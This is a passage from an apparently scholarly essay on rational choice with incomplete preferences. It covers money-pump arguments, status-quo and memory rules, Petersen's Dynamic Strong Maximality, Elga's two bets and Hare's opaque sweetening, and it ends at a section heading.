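A person spends money now and again later. Their later income will be either 3 or 5, and they think the probability of 3 is between 1/6 and 1/3. They can borrow now without interest, and there is a small chance that someone will later offer them insurance. For each unit the insurance costs if income is high, it pays two units if income is low. The utility of spending x in either period is log(1 + x).

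If they ignore the possibility of being offered insurance, borrowing 2 is an undominated plan, which leaves them 1 to spend later if income is low and 3 if it is high. When the insurance is offered, buying it would help if the probability of low income is 1/3 but hurt if it is 1/6, so they have no preference for buying, and under inertia they don't buy it. But they could have done better by borrowing slightly more at the start and planning to buy a little insurance if offered. That plan has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer is.

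This person never accepts a bad trade. They end up with a dominated plan because they decided how much to borrow without considering an offer that might come later, and being cautious about the offer cannot fix that.

### Does staying put protect the agent from harm?

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, makes a stronger case for keeping the status quo. People often keep what they have even when they would not have chosen it over the alternative if they had started with neither. Behavioural economists usually explain this by assuming that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether people's decisions make them better or worse off. He suggests that their preferences stay the same but are incomplete. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect people to stop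 doing so over time.

Choices made this way can look inconsistent. An agent that starts with A− keeps it when offered B, and one that starts with B keeps it when offered A. Someone who read these choices as preferences would conclude that the agent ranks A− above B and B above A, although it prefers A to A−. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) regards such intransitive choices as compatible with rationality. What the agent ends up with depends on where it starts, but it loses nothing because it moves only to something better.

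More recently, Mandler (2025) has defended this view in *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of *Economics without Preferences*, arguing that agents can violate Completeness or Transitivity without making decisions that leave them worse off. They can protect themselves by keeping the status quo until they get an unambiguously better offer. Mandler also explains in the book that people can be "of several minds" about a trade-off when the goods do not provide different amounts of some common benefit. This is much like Wentworth's picture of subagents.

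Mandler is right that the protection is complete if harm means ending up worse off than one started, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can always refuse to trade. But if harm includes ending up with less than one could have had, an agent that keeps A in the single-sweetening tree is harmed. Some agents, such as the clarinettist whose orchestra has closed, also have no status quo to keep.

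Philosophers and psychologists have also taken up the rule. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield uses it against Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who claim that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. He responds that rational agents might regard some of the options as incommensurate and reasonably stick with the status quo. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to give a rational analysis of several supposed biases, including status quo maintenance and the sunk cost effect. The two rules in this section therefore look less strange, since people seem to follow rough versions of both.

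### Picking deliberately, or not picking at all

So far the agent has tossed a coin wherever its rule allowed, which may be part of the problem. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that someone who systematically randomises between options they cannot compare may go through a chain of decisions that loses them money. They can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. Randomising between options to which they are indifferent does not lead to such a loss, because making one option even slightly worse leads them to prefer the other, whereas options they cannot compare can remain incomparable after such a change.

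But deliberate selection helps only if the selections fit together. An agent that deliberately accepts every offer in the chain of swaps loses faster than one that tosses a coin, while an agent that always selects the A-version keeps A throughout. Randomising is not always harmful either. An agent with the memory rule can toss a coin over the first swap and still avoid a dominated outcome, because the rule limits what it may do afterwards.

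A more drastic solution is to choose nothing. In *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, Gerasimou (2016) describes an agent that picks an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and otherwise puts off the choice. He illustrates this with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide and left with neither. Schelling would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

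Gerasimou says that such an agent's choices are consistent enough to protect it from money pumps, including those that Danan and Mandler describe. But the agent can be worse off immediately. In his model it would take any one of the options if no other were available, and he accepts that putting off the choice can be objectively worse than taking any of them. Schelling, for example, went home with no encyclopedia, though he would have preferred either one to none.

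Deferring is therefore different from keeping the status quo, as Gerasimou's insurance example shows. Someone who keeps an existing policy stays insured, while someone who has no policy and cannot choose between two goes uninsured. Deferring might be sensible if the person will soon learn how the options compare, but for an agent with permanent gaps in its preferences, it just replaces one dominated outcome with another.

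### What the agent has to remember

The memory rule needs a record of rejected options, but the record doesn't have to be complete. If the agent has turned down both A and A−, it can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. The agent needs to remember a rejected option only if it prefers no other rejected option to that one.

The agent has to remember every option it has turned down. Remembering only the last one would not protect it in the chain of swaps. After swapping A for B−, it would refuse A−−, because it remembers A and A−− is worse. But A−− is then the last option it turned down. If it is offered A−− again, it may accept, because A−− is not worse than itself.

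The length of the record depends on the options. In the chain of swaps, one entry for A is enough to block every later version of it. But if the agent turns down (10, 4), (9, 5), (8, 6) and so on, each needs its own entry, because the agent prefers none of them to any other. Each entry may also have to describe much more than two scores, since the options are whole outcomes. A government that switches between healthcare and criminal justice reform could keep such a record in its files, though its successors would have to consult it.

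The status-quo rule requires much less memory. The agent compares the offer with what it holds, and it can forget how it came to hold it. This makes the rule attractive for a simple agent, or one that might lose its memory partway through a tree. If an agent following the memory rule forgot A after the first swap in the single-souring tree, it would be back to tossing a coin between B and A−.

But the agent does have to know its status quo, which isn't always obvious. At the start of the four-outcome tree, it may hold nothing. Bewley raises the same difficulty about a person who plans their whole life in advance, since the plan's starting position is unclear. When new options come as a surprise, he takes the status quo to be whatever the person was already planning to do. Someone following this version of the rule has to remember their plan, even if they can forget the options they rejected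 while making it.

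## Does it help to choose among whole plans?

An agent that considers one offer at a time can pass up something better without noticing, as an agent following the status-quo rule does in the single-sweetening tree. The agent could instead list every complete plan, discard any plan whose outcome is worse than another's, and choose from the rest.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's version of this idea, the *Caprice Rule*, uses a set of utility functions, such as the income and enjoyment scores. The agent must discard any sequence of choices if another available sequence scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It may then pick any remaining sequence, for any reason or none.

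In the single-sweetening tree, the agent has three sequences to compare.

| Sequence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A = (10, 4) | discard, because A+ is higher on both scales |
| Take B and keep it | B = (4, 10) | allowed |
| Take B, then swap it for A+ | A+ = (11, 5) | allowed |

The agent must therefore give up A, although it doesn't prefer B to A. It can then keep B or go on to A+, because it has a preferential gap between B and A+. An agent that admits only weights between 0.45 and 0.55 for income, however, must go on to A+, because at those weights A+ is worth at least 7.7 and B at most 7.3.

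The single-souring tree is a harder case. At the start, the agent discards the sequence that ends with A−, because A is better. Suppose it gives up A and plans to keep B. At node 2 it can choose B or A−. If it applies the Caprice Rule afresh to those two options, it may take A−, because it prefers neither to the other. The rule prevents this loss only if the agent applies it once and keeps to the result, or still takes into account at node 2 why it discarded A−. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies the second safeguard at every node.

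### Suzumura consistency and Strong Maximality

DSM requires *Suzumura consistency*, a condition weaker than transitivity that the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed in 1976. An agent satisfies it if, whenever X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁, so no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The job candidate with cyclic preferences violates this condition, while the two-scale agent and anyone with transitive preferences satisfy it.

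Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when someone could fill in all the gaps and get a complete, transitive ranking without overturning any preference the agent already has.

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that we should require only this of agents with incomplete preferences, because Transitivity can force them to compare things they have no basis for comparing. His example is a teacher who knows three students' abilities only roughly.

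| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two ranges overlap, the teacher treats the students as on a par in that subject. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, and Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but doesn't have to.

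Now suppose the teacher must choose one of the three for a prize. Maximality permits Ann or Carol, since the teacher ranks nobody above either of them. Bradley objects that Carol is no better than Bob, and Bob is out because of Ann. His own rule, *Strong Maximality*, works by repeated elimination:

1. Eliminate every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Eliminate every remaining option that the agent ranks equally with an eliminated one.
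3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out. The agent may choose anything that is left.

Step 1 eliminates Bob, step 2 eliminates Carol, and only Ann remains. Bradley proves that for finite sets of options, the procedure always leaves at least one option exactly when the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

The example is less convincing than the rule, because if each of two students is clearly better at one subject, many people would say there is a gap between them, not that they are equal. The two-scale agent treats such pairs as gaps. If the teacher did the same for Bob and Carol, nothing would eliminate Carol.

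Strong Maximality and Maximality permit the same options when preferences are transitive, as they are in all the trees with A- and B-versions. If Z ≻ Y and Y ∼ X, then Transitivity gives Z ≻ X, so step 1 has already eliminated X. DSM protects the agent in those trees by applying the rule to plans, including plans that were available earlier.

### The two conditions of DSM

Let Ω(n) be the set of plans available at node n, and let SM(Ω(n)) be the plans in that set which Strong Maximality permits. A plan p is permissible at n under DSM if and only if:

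- **(a)** p ∈ SM(Ω(n)); and
- **(b)** there is no other plan q ∈ SM(Ω(n)) and no earlier node m such that q ∈ SM(Ω(m)) but p ∉ SM(Ω(m)).

(At the earlier node m, "p" and "q" stand for the plans that pass through n and then continue as p and q do.)

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states condition (b) in words as the requirement that no other such plan was previously "more choiceworthy". This has to mean that no other such plan was acceptable earlier when this one was not. If it meant only that the agent didn't strictly prefer another plan, the agent could still take A− at node 2 of the single-souring tree, because it never prefers B to A−.

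With that meaning, the rule prevents the agent from ending up with A− in the single-souring tree. At node 1 the plans lead to A, B or A−, and Strong Maximality permits those that lead to A or B. If the agent gives up A, both B and A− satisfy condition (a) at node 2. But B was acceptable at node 1 and A− was not, so condition (b) excludes A−.

DSM never makes the agent act against its preferences, because condition (b) only narrows down the plans that already satisfy condition (a). Unlike the memory rule, it can never rule out every option, because condition (b) excludes an available plan only if another available plan did better earlier.

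### Three ways of looking ahead

Theorists disagree about how an agent should use a plan. Petersen gives results for each of the three standard approaches rather than trying to settle the disagreement.

At each node, a *naive* agent looks ahead, picks the plan it likes best and takes the first step. It assumes it will carry out the plan and doesn't check whether it will still want to. This can go badly for agents whose preferences change, such as someone who goes to a bar planning to have one drink and always has five.

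A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction, meaning that it predicts what it will choose later and considers only plans it would carry out. The usual method requires a single prediction at each node, but the agent can't make one when it is indifferent or has a preferential gap. In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed *splitting* to solve this problem. At each tie, the agent divides the problem into parts, one for each way of breaking the tie, and solves each part separately. It then picks the solution it likes best.

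A *resolute* agent sticks to the plan it picked at the start. Edward McClennen introduced this approach in 1990, and AI alignment researchers often discuss an informal version called *updatelessness*. Resolute agents never carry out a plan that was suboptimal from an earlier point of view, so they avoid the loss by construction, and Petersen omits formal results for them for this reason. Gustafsson's objections apply where resolute choice requires the agent to act against a preference, but DSM never requires this.

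### What Petersen proves

The post's first six propositions are about how well agents with gaps do over a series of choices. All six assume Suzumura consistent preferences.

| Proposition | Approach | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no foresight | Strong Maximality | without chance, no forcing money pump works |
| 2 | naive | DSM | without chance, a plan is permissible now exactly when its continuation is permissible later |
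| 3 | naive | DSM | the same with chance, if probabilities don't depend on plans |
| 4 | sophisticated | Strong Maximality with splitting | the agent may end up with a dominated outcome |
| 5 | sophisticated | DSM with splitting | without chance, the agent ends up with a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | sophisticated | DSM | the same as Proposition 2 with chance, even if probabilities depend on plans |

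Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if no forcing pump works on it, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, so opportunism is the property to look for.

Proposition 1 is easy to prove. If the agent strictly preferred what it got to what it gave up in every trade of a pump, and also preferred what it started with to what it ended with, its preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

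The result doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument, though, because Proposition 1 is about agents that don't look ahead. In his four-node tree, the agent gives up A for A− because it fears what it might choose later.

The proof of Proposition 2 depends on a property of Strong Maximality called *Set Contraction*. Under this property, if the agent may choose an option from a set, it may also choose that option from any smaller set that contains it.

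1. At the start, DSM permits exactly the plans whose outcomes are strongly maximal in the whole tree. There are no earlier nodes, so condition (b) does nothing yet.
2. As the agent follows one of these plans, it loses options and gains none. By Set Contraction, its plan stays acceptable.
3. Some other plan may become acceptable only because the agent has given up whatever was better. Condition (b) excludes it, because the agent's own plan was acceptable at the start and this one was not.

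An agent that uses DSM from the beginning can therefore reach every strongly maximal outcome and no others. Even if it switches partway through from one plan to another that was also acceptable at the start, it won't end up with a dominated outcome. So naive planning is safe here, although it is risky for people whose preferences change.

If preferences are transitive, DSM is also as permissive as a safe rule can be in trees without chance. It permits every undominated outcome, so any rule that permitted more would permit a dominated one. Petersen's *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, listed as forthcoming on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. According to a note in the post's appendix, the precise statements of these six results are in a final version, and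 most of the post has not been updated to match it.

### Adding chance

Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance nodes under three assumptions:

- *Material Planning:* the agent values a plan at a chance node by averaging over what might happen, weighted by probability. It holds one plan to be at least as good as another exactly when the average is at least as high on every utility function.
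- *Preference Stability:* the agent's ranking of plans does not change as it moves through the tree.
- *Plan-Independent Probabilities:* the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines what the agent can choose from, and the agent plans to take A− after heads even though A would be available. Changing the plan to take A after heads would raise its average by half a point on each scale, whatever it does after tails. The original plan was therefore already dominated before the toss, so DSM would have excluded it. Without the last assumption, changing the plan might make heads less likely, which could cancel the gain.

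Like Petersen's proof, this reasoning changes the plan in just one branch, so it doesn't by itself rule out a loss that appears only when we consider several branches together. Suppose the agent can choose A or B− after heads, and B or A− after tails.

| After heads | After tails | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | (7, 7) |
| A | A− | (9.5, 3.5) |
| B− | B | (3.5, 9.5) |
| B− | A− | (6, 6) |

The first plan dominates the last, so the agent discards the last before the toss. But B− after heads is still part of an acceptable plan, the one with B after tails, and A− after tails is also part of an acceptable plan. An agent that plans again after the toss and ignores what it meant to do in the other branch could therefore be disposed to take B− after heads and A− after tails, which is the plan it discarded. The simplest way to avoid this is to keep to the full plan chosen at the start.

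Proposition 6 uses backward induction, which allows it to drop the assumption of Plan-Independent Probabilities. Petersen gives Sequential Transparent Newcomb as an example of a problem that violates this assumption. In problems of this kind, someone predicts what you will do after seeing the contents of a transparent box, and uses that prediction to decide whether to put money in it. The probability of finding money therefore depends on what you plan to do if you find it.

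A sophisticated agent handles this by considering only the plans it would carry out, and Proposition 6 shows that DSM then gives the same verdicts before and after each event. The agent may still miss the best result. If it knows that it would take everything available, it can't feasibly plan to leave some behind, even if being the sort of agent that did so would make it richer. Petersen therefore claims only that the agent implements strongly maximal *feasible* plans. Agents with complete preferences face the same limitation, so it is not an argument for Completeness.

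### How backward induction can still go wrong

Proposition 4 is the only negative result of the six. Splitting lets an agent look ahead despite the gaps in its preferences, but it isn't always enough if the agent uses Strong Maximality.

A teacher who ranks students as Bradley's does can run into the problem with three different students.

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80–90 | 50–75 |
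| Eva | 60–70 | 70–80 |
| Finn | 65–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Dana above Eva because of maths and Eva above Finn because of English, but leaves Dana and Finn unranked because they overlap in both subjects. These preferences violate Transitivity but are Suzumura consistent.

At node 1, the teacher can give the prize to Finn or go on to node 2 and choose between Dana and Eva. Working backwards, the teacher would pick Dana at node 2, so the choice at node 1 is between Finn and Dana. The teacher doesn't rank these two, so either is a solution when the problem is split by node. The teacher may therefore give the prize to Finn, although Eva ranks above Finn and could have had it.

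Eva has already dropped out by the time the teacher considers Finn. Petersen says the resulting failure occurs because the comparisons are local and because Strong Maximality violates *Set Expansion*. Under Set Expansion, if a rule permits two options from a small set and one of them from a larger set, it must permit the other from the larger set too. Strong Maximality permits both Dana and Finn when they are the only candidates, but only Dana once Eva is added.

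DSM fixes this because condition (a) applies to every plan available at node 1, including the plan to go on and pick Eva. The teacher would never carry out that plan, but it still eliminates Finn. The only acceptable plan is to go on and pick Dana. More generally, by Proposition 5, backward induction with DSM and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal outcome when no chance is involved.

Giving Finn the prize may not be a mistake. Only Eva beats Finn, and the teacher would rightly pass her over for Dana. Someone who thinks only feasible plans matter could say that Eva is irrelevant at node 1.

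This difficulty does not arise if preferences are transitive, because Dana would then rank above Finn. More generally, for every dominated outcome in a finite tree, there is an undominated one that the agent prefers to it. The undominated outcome can't be eliminated at any node, so it is the solution to some part of the decision problem. When the agent compares the solutions to all the parts, it rules out the dominated outcome. Splitting the problem is therefore enough for the two-scale agent to avoid dominated outcomes in trees without chance.

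### DSM in the Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson designed his four-node tree to catch agents who look ahead, so it is the most important test. The possible outcomes, in the order the agent can reach them, are A−, A−−, B, B− and A. Only A and B are undominated.

| Node | Offer | What DSM permits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | refuse | A is still available and better |
| 2 | A−− | refuse | A is still available and better |
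| 3 | B | accept or refuse | the agent has a gap between B and A |
| 4 | B− | refuse | A was acceptable earlier and B− was not |

The agent ends up with A or B. Condition (a) is enough at the first three nodes, and condition (b) matters only at node 4, where the agent has a preferential gap between B− and A.

Gustafsson's argument begins with the claim that the agent might take B− at node 4. A sophisticated agent with DSM predicts that it will keep A there, so it can safely refuse every offer.

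DSM gives up the premise of Decision-Tree Separability. One agent reaches node 4 after refusing B. Another has the same preferences and the same two options, B− and A, but is making its first choice. DSM permits only the second agent to take B−, although the agents differ only in that the first refused an offer that is no longer available.

Anyone convinced by Gustafsson's or Yan's case for ignoring lost options will conclude that rationality can't *require* the first agent to keep A. Petersen's results don't refute this, because they show what happens to an agent that follows the rule, whether or not rationality requires it to. DSM is no worse than the memory rule in this respect, since both let lost options break ties but not override a preference.

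### Six rules in four trees

The table shows every outcome each rule permits, with dominated outcomes in bold. Under "free picking", the agent compares each offer with what it holds and may pick either if it has a gap between them. "Precaution" is Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction.

| Rule | Single-souring | Single-sweetening | Four-outcome | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
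| Free picking | A, B, **A−** | **A**, B, A+ | A, B, **A−**, **B−** | A, B, **B−** |
| Status quo | A | **A** | A, B | A |
| Memory | A, B | **A**, B, A+ | A, B | A, B, **A−** |
| Precaution | A | B, A+ | A, B, **A−**, **B−** | **A−** |
| Memory with precaution | A, B | B, A+ | A, B | A, B |
| DSM | A, B | B, A+ | A, B | A, B |

An agent that picks freely among permissible options can end up with a dominated outcome in every case, because its earlier choices don't constrain its later ones. In the Precaution Money Pump, for example, the agent can refuse B and then accept B−, which is worse.

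The status-quo rule fails only in the single-sweetening tree, where the agent has to switch to an incomparable option before it can reach a better one. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent's reluctance to switch helps, since it refuses all four offers and keeps A.

Memory fails when the agent passes up the better outcome in the very choice that ends the tree, by keeping A in the single-sweetening tree or accepting A− at the start of the Precaution Money Pump. (It accepts A− only if it looks ahead and expects to take B.)

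Precaution fails in the four-outcome tree because it doesn't favor any option at the first choice and doesn't constrain the second choice. In the Precaution Money Pump, following precaution causes the loss.

Memory and precaution each make up for a weakness in the other. Memory makes it safe to refuse every offer in the Precaution Money Pump, and precaution makes the agent give up A in the single-sweetening tree.

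The combined rule and DSM agree on these four trees but differ on another tree from the discussion of memory. One branch leads to a choice between A and B, and the other to a choice between A+ and B−. Precaution doesn't favor either branch, because A is worse than A+ and B− is worse than B. If the agent counts only offers it has directly refused, memory then permits the dominated options, A in the first branch and B− in the second. DSM permits only B in the first branch and only A+ in the second.

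The combined rule can match this if the agent counts every outcome on the branch it passed up as something it turned down. But the agent then has to compare each choice with outcomes throughout the tree, which is most of what DSM requires.

### What planning costs

Choosing among plans takes more foresight than the simpler rules do. The status-quo rule works even if every offer is a surprise. DSM guarantees an undominated outcome only if the agent knows from the start which outcomes it can reach, or at least has probabilities for them. In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that doesn't know about A+ has no reason to give up A. (Petersen has separate results for agents that discover new options along the way.)

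Choosing among whole plans also takes more computation. An agent that gets 20 offers and can accept or decline each one has 2²⁰ possible sequences, slightly more than a million. In the chain of swaps, the agent has far less to compare, because the outcome depends only on how many swaps it accepts. There are 21 possible outcomes, which form 210 pairs. By comparing these pairs, the agent would find that it should accept at most one offer.

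Chance makes this shortcut much less useful. If a coin is tossed ten times before the agent chooses between two options, a full plan has to specify a choice for each of the 1,024 possible series of tosses. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, a number with more than 300 digits. Backward induction avoids listing them all, but gaps also make backward induction harder. An agent with complete preferences can summarise each later node by a single value, but an agent with gaps may have to keep several undominated plans for each node, because it doesn't yet know which will fit best with the rest of the tree.

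Wentworth has raised a related doubt that using small decision trees implicitly assumes many trades will never be offered. Petersen replies that the results don't depend on the tree's size or complexity. That answers the worry about the guarantee, but the agent still has to find a plan that meets DSM's conditions, and in a large tree it may only be able to do so approximately.

Carrying out the plan takes less work than finding it. In a tree without chance, the agent can record only the outcome it is aiming for, or the list of outcomes that were acceptable at the start, instead of everything it turned down, as the memory rule requires. In the Precaution Money Pump, that list is just A and B. But if the agent loses the list before node 4, it can again choose either A or B−.

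## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

In most of the examples so far, the agent has gaps because it cares about two things. An agent that cares only about money can also have gaps if, like Bewley's decision makers, it uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many philosophers would say that such odd evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%, that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga thinks a perfectly rational agent would have an exact probability even here, although two rational agents might have different ones.

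His argument uses two bets and a claim H, to which the agent assigns this range. The agent knows that it will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that its opinion about H won't change in between.

- The bet *against* H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- The bet *on* H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

If p is the probability of H, the bet against H has an expected value of 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p dollars. The bet on H has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars.

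| Probability of H | Bet against H | Bet on H | Both bets | Neither bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 | $0 |
| 0.4 | $5 | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| 0.8 | −$5 | $10 | $5 | $0 |

Across the agent's range of probabilities for H, the expected value of the bet against H runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of the bet on H from −$7.50 to $10. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between taking and refusing each bet, so Maximality permits it to refuse each one. But whether or not H is true, one bet wins $15 and the other loses $10, so an agent that refuses both gives up a sure $5.

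An agent with an exact probability for H never refuses both bets, because it would refuse the bet against H only if it thought H at least 60% likely, and the bet on H only if it thought H at most 40% likely.

### Elga's case against every rule

Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one bet. He looks for a rule that gives this result but still lets an agent with a range take or refuse a bet offered alone.

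Permissive rules such as Maximality allow the agent to refuse both bets. Isaac Levi defended such a rule and accepted this consequence. He thought an agent need not use the same probability in two separate decisions, and that requiring this would make our judgments too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld held a similar view. He repeated a story that General George Marshall called anyone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds a coward, and added that cowards may be rational. Elga offers no further argument against this position. He asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money refusing both bets, and to agree that something has gone wrong.

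Strict rules have the opposite problem. The midpoint rule treats a range of 10% to 80% as if it were 45%, so the bet against H is worth $3.75, the bet on H is worth $1.25, and the agent takes both. The rule also values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, which is strange when the evidence is too vague to fix a probability. The rule may have an even worse problem. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows it can bet in ways that match no exact probabilities.

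Elga then considers three ways of linking the two choices:

- *Narrowing:* refusing the bet against H narrows the agent's range to 60%–80%, so it then wants the bet on H.
- *Planning:* an agent that refuses the first bet plans to take the second, and follows through.
- *Judging sequences:* each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is an irrational sequence. Elga adapts this from a proposal by Caspar Hare and from Brian Weatherson's principle Caprice, which shares its name with Thornley's rule.

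Narrowing requires agents to change their opinions without new evidence. For example, it implies that someone who is unsure whether it will rain and puts on a poncho should become confident that it will.

Against the other two, Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she refuses the bet against H and is then offered the bet on H. In another she is offered only the bet on H. She has the same beliefs in both cases and could win or lose the same amounts from the bet on H, so Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her in both. But refusing the bet on H breaks a plan or completes an irrational sequence only in the case where she has already refused the other bet. If Sally disliked breaking plans, she would have a reason to accept the bet on H, but then she wouldn't care only about money. If she doesn't mind breaking them, Elga finds a ban on doing so no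 more plausible than a ban on breaking mirrors.

This repeats the argument for Decision-Tree Separability, which also applies to DSM. At the start, DSM discards the plan of refusing both bets, because accepting both pays $5 more whether or not H is true. If Sally refuses the first bet, DSM requires her to take the second.

### Which principle should give way?

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a range of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Defenders of such agents can reject different assumptions. Levi rejects the premise that a rational agent takes at least one bet. Anyone who follows Weatherson or uses DSM can keep that premise, but must give up Decision-Tree Separability by letting earlier offers affect later choices.

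Someone could treat the range of probabilities as vagueness, as Broome treats gaps. They could then say, again, that it is indeterminate whether each refusal is rational, but that refusing both is definitely irrational because no probability in the range supports it. A drawback is that some choices are then neither clearly permissible nor clearly forbidden.

It is also possible to keep Elga's premise without looking back. Elga concedes in his errata that one existing rule does so, crediting Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the point. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. An agent that follows it, and expects to go on following it, works backwards:

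1. If it has taken the bet against H, adding the bet on H gives it a sure $5, while stopping could be worth −$5. It would take the second bet.
2. If it has refused the bet against H, the bet on H could be worth −$7.50, while refusing is worth $0. It would refuse the second bet.
3. The first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets.

This rule doesn't help someone who wants to keep gaps in their preferences, though, because it ranks every pair of options by their lowest expected values. Elga also notes that the rule violates some standard axioms of decision theory and sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

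Gustafsson's precautionary backward induction, which is not among the rules Elga considers, handles the two bets without making the agent's preferences complete. Refusing the first bet could leave the agent with nothing, which is worse than the sure $5 it would get by accepting both. Nothing that could follow from accepting the first bet is worse than anything that could follow from refusing it. The agent must therefore take the first bet, and it may then take or leave the second. Sally may take or leave the bet on H in both of her cases, as Elga's argument requires.

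The drawback is that she isn't permitted to turn down the first bet and wait for the second, even though doing so would leave her with a bet she doesn't rank below any of the alternatives. Caution also fails in a harder version of the problem. Suppose the two scores in the four-outcome tree are payoffs in dollars, one if H is true and one if H is false. An agent whose probability for H ranges from 10% to 80% has all the preference gaps that the tree requires, and caution doesn't favour either first choice.

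### A coin and two boxes

Elga's agent has definite preferences over the prizes but doesn't know exactly how likely it is to get them. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers the reverse case, in which the agent knows the exact probabilities but has gaps in its preferences between the prizes. In his puzzle, known as *opaque sweetening*, a fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes, and the agent must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

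In the two-scale example, let the extra dollar add a point on each scale, so that A+ = (11, 5) and B+ = (5, 11).

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | B | A |
| Sweetened box | A+ | B+ |

If the agent judges by *chances*, it should take the sweetened box. The sweetened box gives it an even chance of A+ or B+ and averages 8 points on each scale, while the plain box gives it an even chance of A or B and averages 7.

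If the agent judges *state by state*, it may take either box. The choice is between A+ and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails. The agent has a gap between the two options in each case, so it can be certain that it doesn't prefer what is in the sweetened box to what is in the plain one.

Hare develops two competing extensions of standard decision theory to handle this problem. On one, *prospectism*, the agent considers every coherent way of filling in the gaps in its preferences, and prefers one option to another if it has higher expected utility on all of them. The agent therefore prefers the sweetened box, because A+ and B+ together are worth more than A and B together however the gaps are filled. Bales and colleagues reject prospectism for this reason. They argue that an agent may always take an option that can't turn out worse than the alternatives, and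 the plain box is such an option.

We can support the state-by-state view by imagining that the agent looks inside the boxes before choosing. Whatever it saw, it could permissibly take the plain box. If it knows this in advance, it seems odd that it must take the sweetened box just because the lids are closed. Judging by chances also makes the plan "look, then take the plain box whatever is in it" worse than the plan "look, then take the sweetened box", even though taking the plain box is permissible whether the coin lands heads or tails. The state-by-state view avoids this mismatch between plans and choices.

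*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) replies that we can't always adopt the attitudes we know we would have with more information. Suppose one ticket gives the agent A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives it A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows that it won't be indifferent between the tickets once the coin has landed, but it should still be indifferent now. Someone who argues that the agent should lack a preference now because it will lack one later has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out indifference between the tickets.

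They also argue that we should look at the reasons behind the agent's preferences, not only at which outcome it prefers overall. In their example, one career pays better and the other is more fulfilling. When a coin determines which career goes with which option, the reasons based on fulfilment cancel out. If one option is sweetened by adding a dollar to the salary in both careers, the agent has a financial reason to choose it and no overall reason against it.

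The same point can be illustrated without sweetening by a choice between two job packages. The plain package is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain package, even if they have a preferential gap between it and each possible result of the mystery package.

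### Is judging state by state consistent?

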